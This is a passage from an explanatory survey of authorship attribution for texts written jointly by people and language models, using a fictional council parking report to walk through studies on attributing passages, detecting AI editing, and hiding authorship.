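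The lower accuracies were also somewhat generous. When a document had three authors, the researchers took their standard classifier's three highest-ranked suspects, but in practice the number of authors would be unknown. Earlier work used an easier standard, which required finding only one of a paper's authors. Dauber and colleagues report that a system called deAnon chose among 1,405 possible authors of academic papers, using both text and citations. Its first guess was one of the paper's authors 39.7% of the time, and its first ten guesses included at least one author 65.6% of the time.

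A separate experiment came closer to naming the author of each passage. The researchers used the revision history to assign every sentence to the account that first added it, and kept runs of 100 to 400 words by one account. They pooled each account's passages and tried to identify its owner. This worked better than naming everyone who wrote an intact document, but Dauber and colleagues concluded that it needs a lot of data. Pooling would also help with the parking report if Joel had written five scattered passages and the manager already knew that one person had written them all.

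The revision history does not always identify one clear author for a sentence. In an article on a fictional explosive, one person wrote the opening sentence, and another changed its first word from "The" to "An" and added a clause at the end. Taken literally, the rule attributes the edited sentence to the second person, because it first appeared in that form in the second person's revision, although the first person wrote most of it.

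In *A scalable framework for stylometric analysis of multi-author documents*, Sarwar, Yu and colleagues (2018) proposed the Co-Authorship Graph, a technique for identifying who wrote a document with several authors. Dauber's thesis (2020), *Stylometric authorship attribution techniques and analysis for collaborative platforms*, extended the work to three attribution problems on two platforms. Dauber notes that most attribution research still assumed one author per document.

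### Language models taking turns

*CollabStory* (Venkatraman, Tripto and Lee, 2024) replaced the human authors with LLMs. The researchers took story ideas from a Reddit forum for writing prompts and gave them to five open models: Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Orca 2. Between one and five models wrote each story, each writing one part in turn. The 900-word target was divided equally, so two models had to write 450 words each and five had to write 180 each. The researchers varied the order of the models so that no model always wrote the openings or endings.

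The first model received the story idea. Each later model received a summary of the story so far, in fewer than 80 words, and the story's last sentence. The researchers discarded stories in which any part had fewer than 50 words. They also removed two obvious signatures, the title between hash signs that Gemma tended to start with and the phrase "The end" that Llama tended to finish with. This left 32,503 stories with an average length of 725 words.

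They trained five classifiers, from a simple word-counting method to neural models such as RoBERTa, on 70% of the stories and tested them on the rest. There were four tasks:

- **One model or several?** F1 was about 0.8 or more, and was higher for stories by five models than for stories by two.
- **How many models?** Scores were low overall. Stories by a single model were the easiest to classify, and only BERT and RoBERTa exceeded 0.72 on stories by four or five.
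- **Did the same model write these two neighbouring sentences?** The neural classifiers scored above 0.8.
- **Which model wrote this part?** Venkatraman and colleagues put the scores between 0.6 and 0.75, whatever the number of models.

For the last task, the researchers had already separated the parts, so the classifier did not have to find any boundaries. The table shows the best average F1, averaged over every model that has a score.

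| Models per story | Target words per part | Models with a score | Best average F1 | Gemma | The other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.70–0.78 |
| 2 | 450 | 5 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.56–0.63 |
| 3 | 300 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.67–0.71 |
| 4 | 225 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.66–0.73 |
| 5 | 180 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.56–0.69 |

The researchers expected longer parts to be easier to attribute but found no such pattern. Differences in the number of candidates may have hidden it. Orca 2 has scores only for stories by two or five models, and those rows have the lowest averages. It is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so adding it gives the classifier another candidate that is closely related to an existing one. Among the rows with four candidates, F1 falls slightly as the parts get shorter, from 0.80 to 0.75.

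Gemma raises every average, and without it they would be between about 0.59 and 0.74. Gemma tended to stop early. After the opening part, its contributions averaged 125 to 157 words, compared with 171 to 198 for the other models, so a classifier could partly recognise Gemma by length.

The stories differ from most shared documents because the models take equal turns. Each model writes one long block and never edits another's words, so the stories contain no short insertions or sentences revised by a second model. Venkatraman and colleagues list the equal portions as a limitation. The handovers may also help the classifiers. In one story, a girl receives a silver orb from the village elder on her eleventh birthday, but the next model, which saw only a summary, has her receive a wooden box. A model working alone wrote its story in one turn and had no reason to make such mistakes. A classifier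 could therefore use signs of a handover to separate shared stories from solo ones. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed stories in which one model took all five turns.

All five models also date from 2023 or early 2024, and the largest had 13 billion parameters. The scores therefore show little about how hard it is to tell apart the LLMs that people use in late 2026.

### Using a current LLM to name the author

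Desai and colleagues tested whether current LLMs can recognise one another's writing without training examples or a list of candidates. They collected 25 stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces by each of 34 models from 11 laboratories, reusing existing texts for some models. They then asked five LLMs which laboratory and model had produced each text.

| LLM doing the naming | Right laboratory, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right laboratory, texts from the other eight | Right model, all texts |
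|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The best LLMs can tell that Claude wrote a text, but seldom which Claude model. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. For the 2026 texts, it usually named an older model from the same laboratory, probably because it had seen more of that model's writing.

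When an open-set method does not answer "none of these", it may attribute a text from a less familiar laboratory to a better-known one. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. Desai and colleagues note that this fits reports that Chinese laboratories had trained models on Claude's output. In their explanations, the LLMs mentioned the same dry wit in these texts as in Claude's. Most of the other open models that they took for Claude showed few of its particular traits, which suggests that in those cases the LLMs fell back on a laboratory they knew.

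According to the explanations, the models also punctuate differently, with Claude putting spaces around dashes, GPT leaving out the comma before "and" in a list, and Gemini mixing curly and straight quotation marks. If the council applies its house style to the parking report, all these clues disappear.

The tests on people used 18,677 texts from six sources, all private or recent. Fable 5.2 named an author for 46% of the 120 research papers from October 2026. These papers are the texts in the study most likely to be mixed, since most papers have several authors, but naming any one author counted as a success. Much of the evidence came from the topic. In a smaller test on 34 papers, Opus 5.5 named an author for 12% of them from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Identifying a team by its research topic does not show which member wrote the introduction.

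Longer texts were easier to attribute here too. Fable 5.2 identified the author for 13.8% of stories with fewer than 500 words and 43.3% of those with more than 4,000, though each figure is based on only about thirty stories. AI prose had a larger effect. Pangram labelled 770 of 1,559 public peer reviews as AI-generated, and the LLMs named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of these. Some of these reviewers may have been less well known, but the gap suggests that little of a person's recognisable style remains when an LLM writes the words.

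Marta and Joel are probably unknown to any LLM, and more reasoning helps little with such writers. Of the Reddit accounts it did not know, Fable 5.2 identified none at low, medium or high reasoning effort and 8% at maximum effort. The study deliberately supplied no writing samples, so it does not show how well an LLM would compare the disputed passage with Marta's and Joel's old reports.

### Whether a model's traces survive editing

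In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested how much a text can change before its source becomes unrecognisable. They gave 799 prompts to eight LLMs from different families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, to identify the source from layout and structure, stylometric counts, short sequences of words and characters, and a numerical representation of meaning. All the responses to a prompt went into either the training or the test portion, so no test prompt appeared in training. Random guessing among the eight models would be correct 12.5% of the time.

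| Change to the text | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy with layout and structure alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Words cut from the beginning and end | 76.1% | 48.8% |
| The same, with formatting removed | 71.9% | 41.9% |
| The same, with capitals, punctuation and symbols also removed | 67.0% | 25.6% |
| An LLM paraphrases about a third of the sentences | 77.9% | 50.9% |
| An LLM paraphrases the whole text | 71.9% | 48.1% |
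| Full paraphrase, then all the cuts and removals above | 55.9% | 23.1% |

Removing punctuation and layout weakened the evidence from word choice much less than the evidence from layout and structure. Word and character sequences alone were enough to identify the source of 80.1% of the unchanged texts and 67.8% after all three removals. Identification became least reliable when the removals were combined with paraphrasing, which changes the words themselves.

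Some of the texts were a kind of mixed text, since an LLM had paraphrased a third of their sentences. But the classifier only had to identify the original model, not the paraphraser or the sentences it had changed.

Accuracy is lower for short passages. In the most heavily altered texts, it was about 50% with the full text, 27% with 50 words from the end, and about 22% with 50 words from the beginning or middle. The type of request mattered as much. On prompts it had not learned from, the classifier named the source of 95.3% of texts giving arguments or advice, but only 35.9% of texts the LLM had rewritten and 39.4% of texts in which it had combined supplied sources. Modarres and colleagues suggest that such tasks leave a model less freedom to write in its own way. Polishing Joel's sentence about the bicycles is a rewriting task, so this result is directly relevant to shared reports.

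Closely related models are harder to separate. For pairs of Llama models, accuracy ranged from 61% to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier is also closed-set, so it would assign text by an unfamiliar model, or by Joel, to one of the eight models.

### A test that needs no training

A statistical test can check one particular model against a text without any labelled examples. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, base theirs on two averages. Log-perplexity measures how surprising the actual words are to model $A$, and entropy measures how surprising $A$ would expect its own words to be at the same points:

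$$\ell_A = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_n(y_n), \qquad h_A = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{y} p_n(y)\log p_n(y)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, $y_n$ is the token at position $n$, and $p_n$ is the probability $A$ assigns to a token at that position, given all the tokens before it. If $A$ wrote the text by sampling from its own probabilities, the two averages should be close. The test therefore attributes the text to $A$ if $|\ell_A - h_A| \leq t$, where $t$ is a tolerance chosen by the user.

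Suppose, as in the Fast-DetectGPT example, that $A$ always gives three possible words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its entropy is 1.03. Always choosing the least likely word gives a log-perplexity of 1.61, and always choosing the most likely gives 0.69. With a tolerance of 0.2, the test rejects $A$ as the source of either text, because $A$ would use the three words in proportion to their probabilities and its log-perplexity would be near 1.03. The difference $\ell_A - h_A$ is the Fast-DetectGPT total with its sign reversed, divided by the text's length. A detector treats very predictable text as stronger evidence of AI writing, but this test counts both very predictable and very unpredictable text as evidence against $A$.

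This is an open-set test because it can reject every source except $A$. Radvand and colleagues also give a closed-set version for choosing between two groups of known models, such as those an employer allows and those it forbids. It chooses the group containing the model that gives the passage the lowest log-perplexity. If a passage scores 2.1 under Llama and 2.6 under Qwen, the test chooses Llama's group, even if a person wrote it.

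Radvand and colleagues prove that for both versions the chances of error shrink exponentially as the text gets longer, provided that the sources differ by some minimum amount. For the open-set version, the chance of missing a text that $A$ really wrote is at most

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{N t^2}{(8.16 \ln K)^2}\right)$$

where $K$ is the size of the model's vocabulary and $t$ is not extremely large. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a very loose tolerance of 1, a text needs about 34,000 tokens before this limit falls below 5%. Halving the tolerance makes the required length four times as great. The formula therefore gives no useful guarantee for a ten-sentence conclusion.

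In experiments, the test did far better than its guarantee. Four models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen) each continued the first 30 tokens of 500 news articles and 500 Wikipedia passages, to a length of 300 tokens. The closed-set version attributed a text to the wrong model at most 2% of the time. It missed at most 4% of the texts by Llama 2, Falcon and Qwen from either source, but 14% and 10% of those by Llama 3, which has a close relative in the set. In a separate comparison with human writing, 30 to 150 tokens were usually enough to come within two percentage points of the result at 150 tokens.

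The test is hard to apply to the LLM's part of the parking report for three reasons. First, the probabilities depend on the prompt, and the manager has the preceding sentences but not what Marta and Joel typed into the chat. Second, the manager needs the probabilities themselves, which Anthropic's interface for Claude does not provide. Repeated sampling can estimate them, but Radvand and colleagues needed about 1,000 samples per token to nearly match the exact values in most settings, which would be about 250,000 samples for a conclusion of 250 tokens. Third, human words mixed into a passage shift its score. In the comparison with human writing, a person wrote the first 30 tokens, which was enough to make the researchers switch to a one-sided rule that flags text only when $\ell_A - h_A$ is low.

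Other tests pool evidence across many texts. In *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025) test whether one model produced most of a large collection of code. Their tool, Anubis, sorts the samples by how probable each is under the suspected model, draws new samples from that model, and checks whether the two sets have the same distribution. The researchers tested it on collections that mixed code from the suspected model and a second model. With about 2,000 samples, Anubis ranked a collection mostly by the suspected model above one mostly by the other at least 90% of the time, if the suspected model's shares in the two collections differed by at least 70 percentage points, such as 85% and 15%. Anubis assesses the collection as a whole and does not identify which model produced each sample.

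### Results from mixed texts and from single-author texts

Only two of these groups of experiments named the authors of passages from mixed texts, and in both the researchers supplied the passages.

| Experiment | Texts | Source of the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Dauber and colleagues, whole articles | Mixed, by several people | None, since the program names the authors of the whole article |
| Dauber and colleagues, separate passages | Mixed, by several people | Revision history |
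| Venkatraman and colleagues | Mixed, by several LLMs | The researchers' record of who wrote each part |
| Desai and colleagues | One source per text, except for the research papers | None |
| Modarres and colleagues | One LLM per text, sometimes paraphrased by another | None |
| Radvand and colleagues | One LLM or person per text, apart from the human openings | None |
| Canonne and colleagues | One LLM per sample, but mixed collections | None |

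None of them tested a document in which people and LLMs had both written passages and a program had to find each passage before naming its author. Errors from the two steps accumulate. If a program located 45% of the passages, roughly what the *DAMASHA* tagger achieved under its looser rule, and then named the right author for 75% of those, it would correctly locate and name about a third of all the passages. Even this estimate assumes that misplaced boundaries do not make naming harder. If the program puts the start of the conclusion three sentences too early, the passage it tries to attribute to an LLM contains three sentences by Joel.

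## Judging a text that one author wrote and another rewrote

Joel's sentence about the bicycles went through three versions:

1. Joel's draft: "We counted 212 bikes on the Tuesday, which is loads more than we'd planned for."
2. The LLM's polish: "On Tuesday, staff recorded 212 bicycles, well above the planned figure."
3. Marta's revision: "On Tuesday, we recorded 212 bicycles, well above the planned figure."

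When one author rewrites another's text, the authorship is layered, so the final version has no boundaries between authors for a program to find. Thai and colleagues call such text homogeneous, in contrast to heterogeneous text, where every token has a single author. In their extreme case, an LLM replaces every word of a person's paragraph with a synonym, so all the words come from the LLM but the ideas are still the person's.

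Boundary methods also fail for a practical reason. They look for a place where the detection scores shift, but if the LLM polishes all forty sentences of the parking report, the scores all rise together and there is no shift to find. If it polishes only the second half, a program may find a shift after sentence 20, but that boundary separates polished sentences from unpolished ones and does not show who drafted either half.

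An analyst may still be able to find out who wrote the first draft, who edited last and how much the editing changed. The order of the writers matters because rules often depend on it. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Actor*, point out that academic policies often let an LLM polish a person's text without disclosure but forbid people to disguise an LLM's text as their own.

### Paraphrasing a text three times

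Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, tested how long traces of the first author last in a rewritten text. The title refers to the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has gradually replaced every plank. The researchers used seven collections of human writing, including news articles, scientific abstracts, Reddit posts and reviews, and added texts on the same subjects by six LLMs of the time. They trained classifiers on half of this material to identify a text's source as human or one of the six LLMs.

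Four programs then each paraphrased the other half three times, starting each new round from their own previous output. ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2 are general LLMs. Dipper and Pegasus are specialised paraphrasers, and Pegasus rewrites one sentence at a time. The table shows how well the best classifier, the neural model BERT, could still identify the original source.

| Paraphraser | F1 on the originals | After one paraphrase | After two | After three |
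|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Dipper | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Pegasus | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

ChatGPT's first paraphrase cut F1 by 57%, and each later one cut the remaining score by only about 6%. To explain this, Tripto and colleagues compared each paraphrase with its original on style features and on a numerical representation of its meaning. Style changed much more than meaning, and most of the change came in the first round. ChatGPT apparently makes a text more like its own writing, so a second paraphrase changes little. BERT's mistakes fit this explanation, since it mostly attributed ChatGPT's paraphrases to ChatGPT, while its errors on Dipper's paraphrases were spread more evenly over the possible sources.

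A simpler classifier based on word frequencies began lower, at 0.61, but did slightly better than BERT on the text ChatGPT had paraphrased three times (0.32 against 0.29). This is probably because it relies more on topic vocabulary, which paraphrasing tends to keep. Even 0.29 is about twice the score that guessing among seven sources would give.

The classifiers had trained only on original texts. The large first drop therefore shows that the clues they had learned were gone, but other clues to the first author may have survived. The instruction also asked ChatGPT only to paraphrase the text and keep a similar length. An LLM told to preserve the tone might keep more of it.

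### Does a paraphrase have a new author?

Tripto and colleagues scored the same classifier under two rules. When ChatGPT paraphrases a text by LLaMA, the text still counts as LLaMA's under the traditional rule but as ChatGPT's under the alternative one. On the news articles, ChatGPT's first paraphrase lowered F1 from 0.72 to 0.26 under the traditional rule but only to 0.65 under the alternative one. Averaged over all the collections, F1 dropped by 57.1% under the traditional rule and 6.9% under the alternative one.

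They conclude that who counts as the author depends on the purpose. In a scientific article the ideas matter most, so an LLM that rewords it does not become its author. AI-text detection, by contrast, depends on whose word probabilities a text follows, and a heavily paraphrased text follows the paraphraser's. They argue that substantial paraphrasing should therefore change authorship in detection, and that it makes little sense to fault a detector for not naming the original source. They suggest that researchers develop a measure of how much authorship a paraphrase preserves, with a threshold beyond which the text counts as the paraphraser's. If LLM editing becomes as ordinary as grammar checking, they would recognise both contributors.

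Researchers who use paraphrasing to attack detectors take the opposite view, that the author stays the same however the wording changes, so they count it as a failure when a detector misses a paraphrased AI text. Tripto and colleagues themselves note that a paraphraser's style comes from texts that others wrote and that a user can change it with a prompt, which is a reason to hesitate before crediting the paraphraser.

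The experiment only weakly supports the alternative rule, because that rule makes the task easier. Under it, every text that ChatGPT paraphrased has the same correct answer, so the classifier no longer has to tell seven sources apart. The alternative rule also did not always lead to better scores. When the task was only to separate human text from AI text after ChatGPT's paraphrasing, BERT scored 0.83 on news articles under the traditional rule and 0.60 under the alternative. On Reddit explanations, it scored 0.51 under the traditional rule and 0.88 under the alternative. Using the better score to decide who the author was would therefore give different answers for different genres.

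Accuracy also doesn't measure who is responsible for the text. If the true count was 112 bicycles, the council will want Joel to explain the error, no matter how much of the sentence's wording came from the LLM.

### What an editor leaves in place

An editor who replaces the words may keep the order of the ideas. Joel states a count and then compares it with the plan, and the polished sentence does the same. Li and colleagues propose RACE, a method that uses this order as evidence of who created a text and the wording as evidence of who edited it. A parser splits the text into clauses and links them by function, such as cause, contrast, elaboration or attribution. A neural network then combines the resulting tree with the wording and classifies the text as human, AI, human text that an LLM polished, or AI text that someone "humanized".

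HART, a collection of all four kinds of text, offers some support for the idea. Human writers used more attributions and time relations, while LLMs used more elaborations and causes, and both tendencies usually remained after editing. On a scale where 1 means the same mix of relations, human texts averaged 0.92 when compared with their polished versions and 0.84 when compared with AI-generated ones. But individual scores varied by about 0.1, so many texts would not fit the pattern.

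Li and colleagues set the threshold for each class so that no more than 1% of other texts would be wrongly assigned to it. RACE then detected 99% of the human texts, 84% of the polished ones, 74% of the AI ones and 75% of the humanized ones. Its average, 83%, was about three points above the best of the twelve other methods. Versions of the same base text could appear in both the training and test sets, which may have raised the scores.

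RACE did much worse on genres it had not been trained on. When trained on three genres and tested on the fourth, it averaged 76% on research papers, 60% on essays, 44% on news and 31% on creative writing. Li and colleagues advise against acting on its output without a manual check. They did not test texts that more than two people or models had worked on, as is the case with Joel's sentence.

### A tree of editing histories

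He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DETree*, started from the observation that some editing histories resemble one another more than others do. A Llama text that GPT-4o polished should look more like a Claude text that GPT-4o paraphrased than like a human text that Gemini polished. They built a collection of 16.4 million texts in 1,204 categories, most of which record both a source and an editor. Their program, DETree, arranges the categories in a tree:

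1. Train a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, treating the categories as unrelated.
2. Average the lists within each category and measure how similar every pair of averages is.
3. Join the two most similar categories into a branch, and repeat until one tree holds them all.
4. Regroup the branches, because joining them in pairs can split categories that belong side by side.
5. Retrain the network so that texts from neighbouring categories get similar lists.

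Step 5 aims to satisfy a condition on any three categories $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. If $X$ and $Y$ share a smaller branch than $X$ and $Z$ do, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{sim}(X,Y)] > \mathbb{E}[\text{sim}(X,Z)]$$

where $\text{sim}$ is the similarity between a text from one category and a text from the other. After training, 99.3% of the triples met the condition. To classify a new text, DETree finds the most similar texts in a stored collection and lets them vote, giving the closest ones more weight.

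Texts that the same model had edited in the same way tended to share a branch on the finished tree. He and colleagues also had to decide in advance where to place the human–AI mixtures, and tried three arrangements. In tests of separating human from AI text, average F1 was 97.8% with the mixtures under the AI branch, 97.5% with a branch of their own and 96.0% under the human branch. He and colleagues infer that AI traces are more prominent than human ones in mixed texts, but the gaps are small, so this is only modest evidence.

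### Three authors in sequence

He and colleagues then had Gemma 3 or DeepSeek-V2 polish HART texts that already had a writer and an editor, adding a third author. They measured how well DETree told apart texts whose histories differed in one of the three positions. The figures are AUROC, the chance that the program ranks a random text with one history above a random text with the other, so guessing gives 50%.

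| What differs | The two candidates | Before the last edit | After Gemma 3 | After DeepSeek-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | GPT-4o or a person | 100.0% | 97.0% | 96.2% |
| First author | Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person | 98.1% | 84.2% | 84.1% |
| Middle editor | GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.8% | 76.5% | 82.1% |
| Middle editor | GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99.5% | 68.7% | 68.0% |

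The last editor was easy to identify, with scores between 97.7% and 100% in three comparisons. He et al. explain that the first author sets a text's direction and ideas, which are hard to edit away, while the middle editor mainly rephrases the text and the last editor rephrases it again.

The evidence about first authors is weaker than it looks in the table. In the three-author texts, the same model was the middle editor for both AI and human drafts, but it was told to "humanize" the AI drafts and "rephrase" the human ones. DETree may have detected the difference between those instructions as well as the difference between first authors. The comparison of middle editors doesn't have this problem, because their instructions matched.

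In the experiment, the last editor was always an LLM told to polish the text, whereas Marta, the last editor of Joel's sentence, changed only one word. The LLM that edited the parking report before her is therefore the most visible of the three contributors. Heavier rewriting afterward presumably hides a middle editor better, and an LLM's full polish changes far more of the text than a colleague's correction.

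DETree also only had to choose between two histories that He and colleagues had prepared. None of these tests required a method to work out how many people or models had handled a text with an unknown past.

### Six kinds of collaboration at PAN 2025

*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a PAN contest on a version of this problem. Teams had to sort texts into six classes, two of which differ mainly in whether the human or the machine wrote first. The organisers supplied about 289,000 texts for training and tested the entries on 140,756 others, mostly from collections not used for training.

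Twenty-two teams submitted results. The organisers ranked them by macro recall, the average across classes of the share of each class's texts that were correctly identified, so a class of 2,557 texts counted as much as one of 43,154. The winning team, mdok, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small LLM, and scored 64.5%. A plain RoBERTa model scored 48.3%, down from 68.7% on the development texts. The table breaks down the winner's answers.

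| True class | Test texts | Found by the winner | Commonest wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully human | 34,509 | 62.7% | Machine-polished (33%) |
| Human, then machine-polished | 43,154 | 85.2% | Machine-humanized (6%) |
| Machine, then machine-humanized | 25,234 | 68.2% | Machine-polished (24%) |
| Human start, machine continuation | 22,802 | 73.5% | Machine-humanized (13%) |
| Deeply mixed, with parts by each | 12,500 | 94.8% | Machine-polished (2%) |
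| Machine, then human-edited | 2,557 | 2.4% | Machine-polished (39%) |

The winning program labelled a third of the fully human texts as machine-polished, so a writer who had never used an LLM would have been more likely to be wrongly flagged than the program's overall accuracy of 74% suggests.

It almost never recognised that a person had edited last. Of the 2,557 machine texts that people had edited, it labelled 68% as machine-polished or machine-humanized and another 17% as fully human. It used the class "machine-written, then human-edited" 1,803 times and was right 61 times. Every team found fewer than 10% of these texts. One cause is that such texts made up less than 0.5% of the training examples. Bevendorff and colleagues also think that human edits often obscure a text's machine origin.

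The high score for deeply mixed texts may be misleading. All the deeply mixed texts in the test came from one collection, which joined human and machine sentences in four fixed patterns using one LLM. A program could score well by recognising that collection without being good at recognising mixed texts in general.

The test texts most like the parking report were a small collection of 1,115 emails, rebuttals, reports and other texts from the organisers' own work. The organisers drafted the texts, had GPT-4o polish them, then edited the results for use. None of the six classes describes that sequence. The collection's three classes are fully human, machine-polished, and machine-written then human-edited, so the final versions presumably carry the last label, although a person wrote the drafts. The overall winner classified 39.6% of the collection correctly, and the team that did best on it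 classified 47.7%. Guessing at random among three equally common classes would get about 33%.

PAN did not repeat the subtask in 2026, according to Bevendorff and colleagues' overview of that year's contests. RACE addresses the same problem with four classes and leaves out texts with separable parts.

### Estimating how much an AI changed

A program can estimate how heavily a text was edited without identifying the editors. EditLens, by Thai and colleagues, uses only the finished text to predict how far it is from the draft. To train it, they had LLMs edit human texts with instructions ranging from "Fix any mistakes" to "Make it more descriptive", and calculated the distance $\Delta$ between each draft and its edited version. One of their two distance measures compares numerical representations of the meaning, and the other is the phrase measure that misses deletions. They then fine-tuned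 LLMs to predict $\Delta$ from the edited version.

Thai and colleagues checked the measures by having three people who read a great deal of AI text compare 100 pairs of edited versions and choose the one in each pair with more AI editing. When they counted a measure as a fourth judge and excluded ties, agreement was moderate, at about 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The measures therefore capture much, but not all, of what readers mean by heavy editing.

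Even a perfect program of this kind would face a limit, which Thai and colleagues express in a formula. The best possible prediction for a finished text $y$ is the average distance over all the drafts $X$ that could have led to it:

$$f^{\star}(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(X, y) \mid Y = y\right]$$

Suppose that half of the texts resembling the parking report began as tidy drafts, at a distance of 0.1 from the final version, and half as rough notes, at a distance of 0.7. The best prediction for all of them is 0.4, although none has that distance. The score is an average over similar texts, so a writer whose tidy draft was only lightly corrected can still receive a 0.4.

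Within that limit, EditLens does reasonably well. On a set of human texts that LLMs had polished to different degrees, its scores correlated at 0.61 with the change in meaning, compared with 0.49 for Pangram, whose scores clustered near 0 and 1. EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy. The version that Shan and colleagues used counts a score below 0.16 as human, 0.16 to 0.63 as edited and anything higher as AI-generated. They also found that "notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times. A program that reads the raw text could rely on such words, so a person who likes them might score higher.

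*MixDetect* makes the estimate word by word and tests it on texts edited in different orders. After an LLM edited a human text, the overall score $S$ rose in 99.5% of pairs from one collection. After experts edited AI texts, it fell in 66.5% of pairs from one collection and in 96.8% from another, where the editors were professional writers. When people revised human essays, the average score barely changed, from 0.01087 to 0.01089, while AI-edited versions of the same essays averaged 0.594. This suggests that the score reacts to AI editing in particular, not to revision in general.

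These comparisons all used a text before and after the edit. Someone with only the finished text can't tell whether the score fell, and a middling score could come from a human draft that an LLM polished or from an AI draft that a person reworked. The program is also better at finding edited words than at judging how much they changed. Given one edited word and one unedited word, it ranked the edited one higher 88.5% of the time, but its estimate of how much a substituted word had changed correlated with the true value at only 0.38.

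*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2026) measures information instead of wording. It divides the information that the human input and the output share by the total information in the output:

$$\text{human share} = \frac{I(\text{output}) - I(\text{output} \mid \text{input})}{I(\text{output})}$$

Information here means surprise, measured in bits. A word carries one bit if a language model gives it a probability of 1/2, and ten bits if the probability is 1/1,024. Suppose the final bicycle sentence carries 50 bits for a model given no information about the trial, and 15 bits for a model given Joel's draft. The human share is then 35/50, or 70%, largely because "212" is hard to predict without the draft. If word order is ignored, six of the sentence's eleven words, or 55%, also occur in Joel's draft. The information calculation requires the human input, but an extension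 uses the text alone to estimate the smallest human contribution needed to produce it.

### What the final sentence can still reveal

Marta's version reads, "On Tuesday, we recorded 212 bicycles, well above the planned figure." These eleven words alone can't show whether an LLM took part, since a council officer could easily have written them unaided. The number suggests that someone with access to the counts supplied the content, although an LLM could also have invented it. Nothing in the sentence identifies Joel, since the LLM removed "loads", "bikes" and "we'd". The experiments above were not designed to identify him anyway, because they all put human writers in one class.

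If the LLM polished the whole report, a program has more evidence to use. DETree's results suggest that a program trained on similar texts could then tell a human first draft from an AI one fairly reliably, and EditLens could estimate how heavily the LLM polished it. Neither program could show that Marta made the final edits, because her changes are too small to outweigh the LLM's style.

With Joel's draft, we could answer more of these questions. Five of the eleven words in the LLM's version also occur in the draft, but "on" and "Tuesday" have moved to the front. *MixDetect* matches only words that stay in the same order, so it would count three words as kept and eight as changed. If each changed word scores 0.4, the sentence has an $S$ of 0.29. Marta's revision restores "we" and lowers the score to 0.25, as most human edits of AI text do. But because the LLM replaced "we" with "staff" and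 Marta changed it back, anyone who compares only Joel's draft with the final sentence will conclude that nobody changed the word. Only the LLM's version or a log of the changes could show that Marta edited the sentence.

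## Hiding who wrote a text or part of it

Suppose again that Joel wants to leak the parking report because the council hid a safety problem. The council has years of his reports and emails to compare it with. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023), a survey of defences, describes a similar real case. Machine Zone, a mobile games company, went to court to learn who had posted a critical review of it on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers. Glassdoor refused to help, and an appeals court sided with Glassdoor.

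Wang then simulated what the company could have learned from style alone, using a text by one of 17 writers with about 6,500 words of known writing each. A classifier that counts function words ranked the true author first, but third after software translated the text into German and back into English. This is a single example, and a writer ranked third out of 17 would still be a suspect.

### Three aims in a mixed text

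When several people have contributed to a text, hiding authorship can mean three different things.

| Aim | What has to change | What can stay |
|---|---|---|
| Hide Joel | The style of Joel's passages, and details that only he would know | Marta's passages and the LLM's |
| Hide everyone | The style of every passage, including habits that Marta and Joel share | The meaning |
| Make the report read as one person's work | The differences between passages | The meaning, and one person's style throughout |

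If only Joel's authorship is hidden, Marta still has evidence that she wrote her part. But if the council knows that only Joel and Marta worked on the report and recognises her passages, it can infer that he wrote the rest. Changing Joel's style can't prevent this, so he needs the council to believe that somebody else could have written the section on the counts.

Hiding everyone removes that clue but also destroys Marta's evidence, and she may not have agreed to it. The rewriting also has to disguise any style that she and Joel have developed together, since Dauber and colleagues' results suggest that a joint style can identify a group.

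Editors usually have honest reasons for making a report read as one person's work, and doing so need not hide who wrote it. If Joel rewrites his section in Marta's style, the boundary between their sections may disappear, but an attributor will probably attribute the whole report to Marta. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) calls this imitation, a kind of obfuscation that causes a text to be misattributed to a particular person.

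Another old idea, from *The Case for Being Average* (2017), is to move a text's measurements towards the average of many writers. The table applies both ideas to Joel's passage from the earlier Delta example, in which the manager counts three words and names the person with the nearest profile.

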